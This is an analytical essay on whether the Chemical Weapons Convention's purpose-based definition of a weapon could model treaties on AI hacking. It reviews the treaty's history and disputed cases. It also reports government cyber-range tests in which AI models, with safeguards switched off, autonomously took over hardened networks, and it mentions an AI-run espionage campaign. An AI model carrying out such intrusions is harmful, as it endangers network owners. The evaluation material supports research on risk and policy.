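# The Chemical Weapons Convention's General-Purpose Criterion as a Model for Agreements on AI Cyberattack

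## Why look to a chemical weapons treaty for rules on AI and hacking?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty whose members promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carries out inspections. Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, counted 193 member states in December 2023. Only four members of the United Nations had not joined. Israel had signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it.

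Eight members declared stocks of chemical weapons and had to destroy them. NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, puts the total destroyed at 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States was the last to finish, on 7 July 2023, when a plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the final item, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the declared stockpiles of all member states were gone, but this confirmation could not cover anything a government had hidden.

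The Chemical Weapons Convention is relevant to AI because of how it defines a weapon. Its drafters had to outlaw poison gas without outlawing the chemical industry, which makes and uses many of the same substances. Under the rule they wrote, known as the general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

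AI raises a similar difficulty. Some models can now find software flaws and break into computer networks with little or no human help, and the people who repair software and guard networks want that ability as much as criminals and hostile governments do. A treaty could try to ban only the hostile use. No government has adopted such a ban, and it is unclear whether the chemical treaty offers a workable model for one.

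### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that allows unauthorised access or damage. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's system, and it rarely takes just a single exploit. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI attackers, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker scans the target, gets into a first machine, secures lasting access to it, steals credentials such as passwords, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines, and finally takes control of the domain, which is the group of accounts and computers managed by one set of administrators.

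An intrusion becomes spying or disruption depending on what the attacker does once inside. A spy copies files or reads messages and leaves the system running, preferably for years. Booz Allen cites an espionage campaign, reported in autumn 2025 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in which AI did almost all the work. A saboteur deletes data, locks it up for ransom or stops the machinery the computers control. Until the attacker acts in one of these ways, the two can look identical to whoever is guarding the network. An operator with control of a domain can usually delete files as easily as copy them.

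Defence and attack overlap even more at the start, when somebody is looking for a flaw. Suppose a program for opening pictures relies on the size stated in each picture file. If the stated size is too small, the program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, and a carefully built file can use that mistake to run its sender's commands. To find the flaw, an engineer at the software's maker and a thief would both feed the program thousands of damaged files, wait for a crash and work out the cause. The engineer will often write a working exploit too, because a demonstration settles arguments about whether the flaw is serious. Their work differs only afterwards, when the engineer repairs the program and the thief keeps the flaw secret.

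The overlap is a problem for AI companies, which train their models to refuse help with hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates by August, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. Attackers' and defenders' requests look much the same, so the company in effect sorted the people making them. Tools built for defenders also reach attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that real attackers had picked up AI hacking frameworks built for red teaming, meaning authorised mock attacks.

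### What AI models can now do

Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps from first scan to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It was the first model to finish the range.

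The network was an easy target because its builders had deliberately left a way in, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model completed the attack on the same test network in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

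The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). The range imitates the network of an invented company with commercial research to protect, and this time AISI planted no route in. Zorz (2026) describes the design in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. Corporate, management and research systems are in three separate sections. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the computers checks for malicious programs.

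Each model started on one computer with a standard set of security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login for it. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research section, which amounts to taking over that section. It received no instructions on how to do this. The task ended at the point where an attacker could go on to either spy or sabotage.

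OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 that finished; an unrelated fault cut off the twelfth (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. These medians are a better guide to what such an attack costs than the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and which Constantin (2026) led with in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI also saw the models work in new ways, devising experiments to test their guesses about the network and building or repairing their own tools.

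Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. No security team was watching, so a model could carry on for 15 hours without anyone removing it from the network. Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off, for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. An accidentally misconfigured router changes the meaning of the result most. It let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines at its edge. Zero Energy therefore measured an attacker who already had a foothold, and it gives little evidence about getting in from outside.

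Other features of the test held the models back. The network had no staff to trick and no cloud services, so there were fewer ways in, and the models had no internet access. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems fair as long as one takes the router into account.

Between April and December, the record went from 3 successes in 10 on a weak network with a planted route to success in every completed run on a hardened network without one. The comparison is rough because the ranges differ, the models come from different companies, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. In a cleaner comparison within the December test, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt on the same range. AISI allows that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

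Tests on real products support the same conclusion. In the FrontierCyber tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models tried to find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. On the easy challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63%; on the hard ones, the rates were 17% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's result supports the rating under the second criterion.

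Real-world attacks have followed a different course from the test scores. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By late November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and they relied on cheap open models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. So far, the problem seems to come less from the strongest models than from widespread use of ordinary ones.

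### Banning a purpose or listing the things

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics. In April 1915 the German army released it from cylinders near Ypres, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. A ban on chlorine would be absurd, and a ban on only the war gases known today would leave governments free to invent new ones. It is hard to outlaw a dangerous thing itself when it is useful, widespread and changing.

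AI cyber capability has the same features. Banks and hospitals need their defenders to find flaws before attackers do. Open models have already put a good part of the ability on private computers, where no company can withdraw it. The ability also changes within months. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used.

Governments usually control dangerous goods with a list. List-based control applies to named or technically described items, whatever their holder intends, so an official can apply it without guessing at anyone's motives. It works less well when the items change quickly. For example, if governments had agreed in mid-April 2026 to restrict Mythos Preview by name, the rule would not have covered GPT-6.2 Astra. If they had instead restricted every model able to finish The Last Ones, by December the rule would very probably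 have covered general-purpose models that companies sell for everyday work, and it would have restricted engineers who use them to repair software as tightly as people who use them to break in.

A purpose-based ban prohibits things according to their intended use. It can cover a gas or a program that nobody had imagined when the drafters finished their text, without restricting the legitimate work of water companies and security engineers. But violations are harder to prove, because a chemical sample or a piece of code does not by itself show what its owner means to do with it. The CWC bans chemicals by purpose and also uses three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, to set out what members must declare and open to inspection.

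To apply the treaty's wording to AI, a drafter would have to set out which uses of the technology stay lawful. Protecting one's own network is an easy case, but spying is harder because governments do a great deal of it and few would sign a treaty that banned it. Drafters would have some experience to draw on, since diplomats discussed rules for cyber weapons modeled on the chemical weapons treaty before AI models could defend or break into networks.

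Governments might agree on a well-drafted prohibition and still have no means of catching those that broke it. OPCW inspectors can visit a chemical factory, look at its equipment and take samples. But an AI model runs in an ordinary data centre, and the same copy can be used both to test a bank's defences and to rob the bank.

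## How does the general-purpose criterion work?

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists what a member must never do with chemical weapons. Article II defines a chemical weapon, and the general-purpose criterion is one clause of that definition. Because the promises in Article I use the defined term, this clause determines what they cover.

### What members promise

*CWC Text Excerpts*, a reprint by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, contains the full list of members' promises. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also may not make military preparations to use them, or help, encourage or induce anyone else to do any of this. They must destroy their stocks, their chemical weapons factories and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another member's territory.

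These promises bind even a country under gas attack. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the treaty's phrase "never under any circumstances" rules out retaliation, even against a state that has not joined, and extends the ban to civil wars and other domestic conflicts. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of gas in war, and many of its members had reserved the right to retaliate with gas.

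Negotiators disagreed over whether the convention should ban military preparations to use chemical weapons. Bernauer's guide to the negotiations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), recounts that Sweden pressed for the ban because it worried that a country might plan, organise and train for chemical war, then leave the treaty and arm itself quickly. Critics replied that such an offence was hard to define and nearly impossible to verify. A ban might also interfere with defensive training, since troops need masks and suits whether they are releasing gas or being attacked with it. The final text nevertheless bans such preparations.

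### Almost any poison, with an exception

Article II starts with a very broad definition of a toxic chemical. In the OPCW's official text, it is any chemical that can kill people or animals, temporarily disable them or permanently injure them through its "chemical action on life processes", regardless of its origin or method of production. Chlorine meets this definition, and so do many medicines and pesticides. An explosive that kills by blast does not, because blast is not a chemical action on life processes. The definition does not cover harm to plants, so a weedkiller meets it only if it can also harm people or animals.

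The definition of a chemical weapon also covers precursors, which are reactants that take part "at any stage" in making a toxic chemical. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about this in 1977. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Americans wanted to include chemicals used in earlier stages of production, while the Soviets wanted to include only those used in the final stage. Precursors are especially important for binary weapons, in which two separate ingredients mix to form the toxic chemical on the way to the target. If the treaty had ignored precursors, a government could have stored the two ingredients apart and claimed to have no chemical weapons.

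Without an exception, these definitions would classify a large share of the chemical industry's products as weapons. Article II(1)(a) exempts toxic chemicals and precursors that meet two conditions. Under the intent condition, they must be "intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Under the quantity condition, their "types and quantities" must be "consistent with such purposes". Bernauer uses "general purpose criterion" for the intent condition alone, but other writers commonly use it for the whole clause.

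A holder has to meet both conditions. A gram of nerve agent is a chemical weapon if its owner plans to poison someone with it. A thousand tonnes of the same agent would be a chemical weapon even if a government said the stock was for medical research, because no medical research could need so much.

As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, the treaty lists the purposes it does not prohibit but does not define "chemical weapons purposes". The drafters therefore did not have to foresee every way of hurting people with chemicals. In practice, this also means that a government under suspicion needs to name a permitted purpose that its chemicals serve.

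Article II(9) contains four groups of permitted purposes:

- Peaceful purposes, including industry, agriculture, research and medicine.
- Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing masks or antidotes.
- Military purposes that do not depend on poisoning as a method of warfare. The U.S. commentary gives fuels, lubricants and cleaners as examples.
- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control, which governments have argued about ever since.

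The Convention's list of permitted purposes is closed, but the category of peaceful purposes ends with "or other peaceful purposes", which can cover industries that did not exist in 1993.

The word "types" rules out some chemicals that a limit on quantities alone would allow. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the U.S. commentary notes that police could not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners, because it is the wrong type of chemical for that purpose. A chemical's packaging can also be unsuited to a permitted purpose.

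Abram Chayes, Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith gave an example of this in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They imagined a stockpile of 105-millimetre howitzer shells filled with a riot control agent, such as tear gas, and tested it against each permitted purpose. Industry, farming and medicine have no use for howitzer shells. An army might want a few to train its troops to operate among toxic chemicals, but it would not need a stockpile for that. The three found no other military use except chemical warfare, and no police use. The shells were therefore chemical weapons. The shells and their number are enough evidence, without a document or witness revealing what the owner planned.

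### Shells, spray tanks and aircraft

Two further parts of the definition cover hardware. Munitions and devices are chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to cause death or harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Equipment is also a chemical weapon if it was specifically designed for use directly in connection with such munitions. The definition opens with the words "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon even if its filling is in another building or does not yet exist.

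The test for hardware is narrower than the test for chemicals. The status of a drum of chlorine can change with its owner's plans, but the status of a shell depends on what its maker designed it to do, which an engineer can often work out by taking it apart. The drafters could use a narrower test for hardware because a separate clause covers the chemicals. The U.S. commentary interprets "directly" as "solely" and concludes that ordinary artillery and aircraft fall outside the definition, even if they can deliver gas. The same goes for munitions that can spread smoke as well as poison, provided nobody designed them specifically for poison. An air force can therefore keep its bombers, but any gas it plans to drop from them is still a chemical weapon.

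### Why the ban covers more than use

The Convention could have outlawed only the hostile use of chemical weapons, as the Geneva Protocol did. The Protocol left its signatories free to develop, manufacture and stockpile gas. Chayes and his co-authors warned that leaving riot control agents out of the criterion would partly restore that situation. A state could then make and test large numbers of howitzer shells filled with these agents, and would break no rule until it fired them in war.

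The general-purpose criterion prevents this by including purpose in the definition of a weapon. A chemical counts as a weapon because of what its holder intends to do with it, and every prohibition in Article I then applies to it. The holder breaches the convention by developing, buying or storing the chemical, perhaps years before any attack. Other governments can then object to the breach while there is still time to prevent the attack.

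The Convention applies the same approach to factories. Under Article II, a chemical weapons production facility includes equipment for making any chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Plants with a capacity below one tonne a year are exempt. Members must destroy such facilities, though they can get permission to convert one in exceptional cases.

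Violations of a ban on possession are harder to prove than violations of a ban on use. After a chemical attack, investigators can examine victims, shell fragments and samples. A tank of a common industrial chemical gives them much less evidence of how its owner plans to use it.

### A stock of thiodiglycol

The quantity condition helps with this problem because it lets an investigator compare a claimed purpose with things that can be counted. For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs.

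Suppose an ink factory holds 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol. It uses about 10 tonnes a month, and its customers' existing orders will use 38 tonnes over the next four months. The stock is roughly what a business of this size might keep, so both conditions appear to be met. An investigator could check this against purchase contracts, production logs and deliveries of finished ink, and could confirm the orders with the customers.

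Now suppose the factory has the same 40 tonnes but its customers need only 2 tonnes a year. That is a 20-year supply, which is hard to reconcile with making ink. Unless the manager can explain it, the stock fails the quantity condition whatever he intends, even if nobody can disprove his claim that all of it is for ink.

He might have a good explanation, such as his biggest customer going bankrupt the week after a delivery. An investigator could check that too, because there would be cancelled contracts and probably attempts to sell the surplus. The treaty sets no ratio of stock to orders at which an industrial chemical becomes a weapon, and no formula for deciding whether all 40 tonnes would count or only the part that no order explains, so somebody has to judge what is normal in the trade.

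A small diversion from a busy factory is much harder to detect. If the factory with the full order book sets aside 2 of its 40 tonnes for a secret weapons programme, those 2 tonnes are a chemical weapon because they fail the intent condition, but the total on the site still looks ordinary. To detect the diversion, an investigator would have to compare the amount the factory bought with the amount that went into finished ink, or obtain shipping papers, messages or testimony from staff. Purchases of other ingredients not used to make ink would be a further clue.

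All these comparisons work because a factory uses up its chemicals. Software is not used up, and one copy of an AI model can do any number of tasks, so a cyber agreement would need some other visible sign of intent.

### Chlorine at a waterworks and in a bomb

The quantity of chlorine in a store is a poor guide to whether it is a weapon. Suppose a waterworks treats 100 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It uses 200 kilograms a day, so a store of 6 tonnes would last a month. The operator can use flow meter readings, dosing records and delivery notes to support its claim that the chlorine is for treating water, and nobody would have reason to call the store a weapon.

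A bomb holding 100 kilograms of chlorine contains half a day's supply for the same waterworks. If soldiers took that much from the 6-tonne store, the loss would be under 2 per cent, which careless record-keeping could hide, so any suspicion would have to come from the bomb. A casing built to burst and release gas is a munition specifically designed to poison, and the chlorine inside it is of a type, or form, unsuitable for a waterworks. After an attack, investigators would look for fragments of the casing, traces of chlorine, injuries typical of the gas and any record of the order to load it.

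Soldiers could also push an ordinary waterworks cylinder of chlorine out of a helicopter. Nobody designed the cylinder as a weapon, so it probably falls outside the munitions clause. The chlorine is still a chemical weapon because the soldiers intend to poison people with it. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, applies the same reasoning to any deliberate release of chlorine intended to harm or kill a person or an animal. The chlorine legally becomes a chemical weapon when the soldiers set the cylinder aside for the attack, before they release it and without any change to the gas itself.

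The criterion works best for a chemical that has few lawful uses and is needed only in small amounts, because any unexplained stock stands out. It is weakest for a chemical that industry handles in huge amounts.

### Where the idea came from

The criterion dates from the years after the Geneva Protocol. The Trench traces it to technical committees of the League of Nations, whose experts needed a way to separate legitimate chemical production from preparations for war. It first appeared in complete form in a draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934.

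Britain brought a version of the general-purpose criterion into the negotiations on biological weapons. The minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that he had presented a draft convention in Geneva on 10 July 1969, according to Hansard (1969), the official record of debates. NTI explains that the draft prohibited making or acquiring biological agents in types and quantities that had no justification for peaceful purposes. Another minister, Joseph Godber, said in Hansard (1971) that the agreed text stemmed directly from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, though it covered much the same ground as the British draft. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and the negotiators finished in September.

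The result was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which has no inspectors. Its Article I bans biological agents and toxins if no peaceful purpose, such as protection or the prevention of disease, can justify their type and amount. The chemical treaty's rule is clearly based on this one, but its drafters made two changes. They added the holder's intention to the test, which in the BWC covers only whether the type and amount are justified. They also added military and police purposes to the permitted ones, presumably because armies and police forces have everyday uses for toxic chemicals and hardly any for germs.

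In *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary committee, Robinson says that the chemical negotiators copied the biological treaty mainly because so many chemicals serve both war and peace, and because new science could overtake a list. He even says that the chemical treaty does not really prohibit chemical weapons, only particular purposes for which people may use chemicals.

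Negotiators also considered more mechanical tests, such as toxicity, which laboratories can measure. In August 1974 the Soviet Union privately gave the United States a draft treaty with a toxicity standard. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 85198 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, sent in 1976, explains why the Americans disliked it. The standard would have banned the extremely poisonous agents that made up a major share of the American stockpile, but not less toxic, still lethal ones, such as hydrogen cyanide, that other countries were believed to hold. Governments will work out whose weapons fall on each side of a numerical threshold, however neutral it looks. They would probably bargain in the same way over an agreement that restricted AI models above a certain score on a hacking test.

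Washington's tentative answer was to combine purpose with two toxicity thresholds. The lower one would separate lethal chemicals from the rest, and the general-purpose criterion would apply to everything above it. The higher one would identify substances so poisonous that negotiators could presume they were useful only as weapons. The telegram suggests setting this higher threshold where a dose of about 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half of a group of test animals. A country could still make such a substance under special controls if it demonstrated a peaceful need.

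In 1979 the two governments agreed on a combination of this kind, and toxicity categories stayed in the drafts for another decade. The categories caused problems of their own. Bernauer reports that negotiators might have had to adjust the top category to include mustard, one of the best-known war gases. The final Article II has no toxicity figures.

Japan was the main advocate of listing the relevant chemicals, and Bernauer thought the general definition too vague to apply without a list. But governments would have quarrelled over the entries. For example, the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to name chemicals that cause cancer and birth defects, and the United States answered in 1977 that the general-purpose criterion would cover them anyway. They also argued through the 1980s over binary weapons, which the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to name and the United States did not. The final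 text mentions binary components as an example of a precursor.

### The lists that do not limit the ban

The treaty still has lists of chemicals, called the Schedules, which guide declarations and inspections. They also add some restrictions. For example, members may make the chemicals in Schedule 1, the most dangerous group, only in small amounts and for a few permitted purposes. But the definitions in Article II, not the Schedules, decide what counts as a chemical weapon, as the U.S. commentary explicitly states. Thiodiglycol is on a Schedule and chlorine is not, but the same test determines whether either one is a chemical weapon.

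The treaty's lists of chemicals, called Schedules, depend on its definition of a chemical weapon. Under the guidelines for Schedule 1, reprinted in a handbook by the OPCW (2019), members are to consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used a chemical "as a chemical weapon as defined in Article II". A new poison can therefore be illegal from the day a weapons laboratory first makes it, even if no official has heard of it. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, makes this point in reply to people who thought the treaty failed to cover the novichoks, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. He writes that the Schedules "never could be" comprehensive and that the ban had always covered the novichoks.

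The drawback of the Schedules is that people tend to treat them as the whole prohibition. The U.S. commentary predicted that most governments would look to them to find out what was forbidden. When Robinson wrote in 2000, the Schedules contained 29 individual chemicals and 14 families, and the OPCW's routine inspections targeted those. The office that each member sets up to carry out the treaty at home was mainly responsible for every other toxic chemical. Robinson thought the British office was making a serious effort to apply the general-purpose criterion, and he regretted that no other country's office was doing as much.

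## How has the purpose test held up in disputed cases?

The Novichok nerve agents were the best-known test of the general-purpose criterion. The Soviet Union had kept them secret, and no Schedule named them when governments signed the convention in 1993. In September 2002, specialists met in Bratislava to prepare for the treaty's first review conference. According to Pearson's report of the meeting, participants thought the drafters would probably have listed the agents if they had known about them in 1992, and wanted them added to Schedule 1. The treaty's members did not add them until 2019.

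In March 2018, attackers put a Novichok agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter Yulia survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the same poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, and Russia denied any involvement.

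The poison was still not on a Schedule, but it was a chemical weapon because killing a former spy is not a permitted purpose. Russia denied carrying out the attack and did not argue that the poison's absence from the Schedules made it legal.

Members of the convention decided in November 2019 to list the Novichok agents, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They adopted two proposals, one of them from Russia. The new entries took effect in June 2020 and mainly affected lawful holders. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reports that laboratories already working with the newly listed chemicals for protective or medical purposes had to be declared within 30 days, with inspections to follow as soon as possible.

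Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW confirmed that he had been poisoned with a Novichok-type nerve agent. It resembled the agents members had just listed, but was not itself on the list. *OPCW confirms that Navalny was poisoned with a toxin resembling Novichok* (2020), from the independent Russian news site Meduza, called the agent "not included under its existing bans" in its headline. This is an easy mistake to make. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) correctly applies the general-purpose criterion.

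Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin found in a poisonous frog. Russia's envoy to the OPCW rejected the accusation as "absurd insinuations" (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026). Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, thought epibatidine unsuitable for the battlefield, but he told Meduza that any toxic chemical can formally fall under the convention (*Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*).

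This case shows that the quantity condition does little to prevent assassination. Chemists have studied epibatidine as a possible painkiller, so a laboratory could have a good reason to keep some, and a fatal dose would be hard to notice in its stock.

### Poisons designed by software

Software can now propose new poisons much faster than governments could list them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment with a program their company used to look for new medicines. The program normally penalized molecules it predicted to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules it predicted would be even more toxic.

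The experiment is a strong argument against relying on a list, even though the researchers made none of these molecules and some might have proved harmless or impossible to make. Officials could not assess 40,000 candidates one at a time, and publishing the dangerous ones would give their structures to anyone who wanted them. The general-purpose criterion does not require either step.

The convention applies less clearly before anyone makes such a molecule. A structure stored on a computer is not a toxic chemical, so it does not meet the definition of a chemical weapon. But Article I also bans developing chemical weapons, and a government that generated such structures to arm itself would arguably have started developing them. Urbina and his colleagues wanted to warn people about the danger, so it was lawful for them to have the same files.

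An OPCW working group on AI published its conclusions in March 2026. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says AI could help the organisation anticipate dangerous chemicals that are not on the Schedules. The group also warned that people could misuse the same tools to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. It was particularly interested in automated laboratories, some of which customers can operate remotely. If a weapons programme needs fewer skilled chemists, investigators lose one of the signs they have traditionally looked for. The group recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring the technology and saw a need for indicators of misuse that it could share with governments.

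These are mainly detection problems. A nerve agent meets the treaty's definition whether AI or a chemist designed it, so the treaty needs no new wording to ban AI-designed agents.

### Tear gas and the meaning of law enforcement

Governments have disagreed far more about the permitted purposes than about new poisons, and tear gas has been the main subject. Tear gas is a riot control agent, which the convention defines as an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Article I forbids members to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", while Article II permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. Police can therefore fire tear gas at a crowd, although soldiers cannot fire it at an enemy in battle.

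In the 1990s, American officials argued that riot control agents were not chemical weapons. The U.S. negotiator Stephen Ledogar told the Senate in April 1994 that the treaty defined them separately and banned only their use in warfare. The text gives this reading some support, because the drafters would seem to have had no need for a separate rule against using tear gas in war if the general definition already covered it.

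Chayes, Meselson and Smith answered this argument in their statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They pointed out that the definition of a toxic chemical includes anything that causes "temporary incapacitation", as tear gas does. The drafters also listed "domestic riot control" among the permitted purposes, which they would not have needed to do if riot control agents were exempt from the test. The United States had long maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, and the three thought the drafters included the separate rule to prevent the same claim about the new treaty.

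Their answer is convincing as a reading of the text, but it leaves open what counts as law enforcement. A government fighting rebels could claim that its soldiers were enforcing criminal law, and one that sent troops abroad could claim to be enforcing international law. To prevent this, the three proposed that "law enforcement" should mean enforcing a country's own law where international law allows it to, normally on its own territory or with the consent of the state concerned. Under their proposal, forces under United Nations authority would need specific permission, and no use of a chemical that would otherwise be a method of warfare could qualify as law enforcement.

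They also proposed defining "method of warfare" as any use of a chemical's toxic effects against enemy fighters, whatever the reason, and any such use against other people that was meant to advance a specific military objective. The rule for fighters was deliberately strict so that armies could not justify gassing the enemy with self-serving claims that they were saving lives.

The three then applied these rules to a 1970s American executive order that lets troops use riot control agents "in defensive military modes to save lives" and gives four examples.

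| Situation in the executive order | Chayes, Meselson and Smith's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling rioting prisoners of war | Lawful | Prisoners are no longer fighters, and the military objective is remote |
| Attackers using civilians as a screen | Unlawful | The gas would also be used against enemy fighters |
| Rescuing aircrews or recapturing escaped prisoners in remote areas | Sometimes lawful | It depends on the location and on whether enemy fighters are exposed |
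| Protecting convoys behind the front from disturbances or terrorists | Sometimes lawful | It depends on whether the attackers are fighters in a war |

The purpose test is hardest to accept in the second row's case, because a commander who used tear gas might sincerely intend to avoid shooting civilians. The three replied that removing an enemy's cover is a military objective, and that civilians blinded by gas would struggle to find shelter from the gunfire. The United States did not adopt their view, and when the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to keep the executive order in force.

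### The Moscow theatre siege and the 2021 decision

The treaty defines riot control agents such as tear gas, but not stronger drugs that make people unconscious, and Chayes, Meselson and Smith saw a loophole in 1994. Members must declare the name of every chemical they hold for riot control, but the treaty has no such rule for chemicals they hold for other kinds of law enforcement. A police force could therefore stock a powerful sedative without telling anyone. The three wanted to close the loophole by treating only riot control agents as a suitable "type" for law enforcement, with an exception for executions. Some governments disagreed and held that the police could use other chemicals too.

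In October 2002, armed Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. Russian special forces released an aerosol of drugs that act on the central nervous system, then stormed the building and freed the hostages. Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* reports that the drugs killed 125 people and calls this the only large-scale use of such chemicals up to 2021. British government scientists later found traces of two powerful opioids in samples from survivors.

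The treaty gave no definite answer on whether Russia's use of the drugs in the siege counted as law enforcement or warfare. Russia was rescuing hostages in its own capital, a clear police purpose. But the militants belonged to a movement fighting the Russian army in Chechnya, so Chayes, Meselson and Smith's rule on enemy fighters might have applied. The drugs also failed their proposed test for police chemicals, because the effects did not disappear soon after exposure. That test, however, was only a proposal by three scholars and not part of the treaty.

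Governments that wanted a definite answer on whether police could spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system needed 19 years to get one. Supporters told the OPCW (2021) that they had spent more than a decade making their case, and they had submitted a draft decision in October 2019. Members voted on 1 December 2021, with 85 in favour, 10 against, including China and Russia, and 33 abstaining. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that spraying these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes".

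The decision covers aerosols but not other methods, such as darts. For aerosols, the general-purpose criterion gives it a wider effect than its wording suggests. If spraying people with a sedative is not a permitted police purpose, then a stock that police keep for spraying is a chemical weapon even if they never use it.

Russia objected to both the content of the decision and the procedure. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision did not name the banned chemicals and that about 10,000 substances could qualify, many of them used in farming and medicine. The second point is weak, because the decision concerns spraying people for law enforcement and does not affect farmers or hospitals. The complaint about unnamed chemicals is stronger. *Development and use of riot control agents* (Crowley and Dando, 2025) supported the decision but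 also called for the OPCW to define the chemicals it covers and publish a list of examples.

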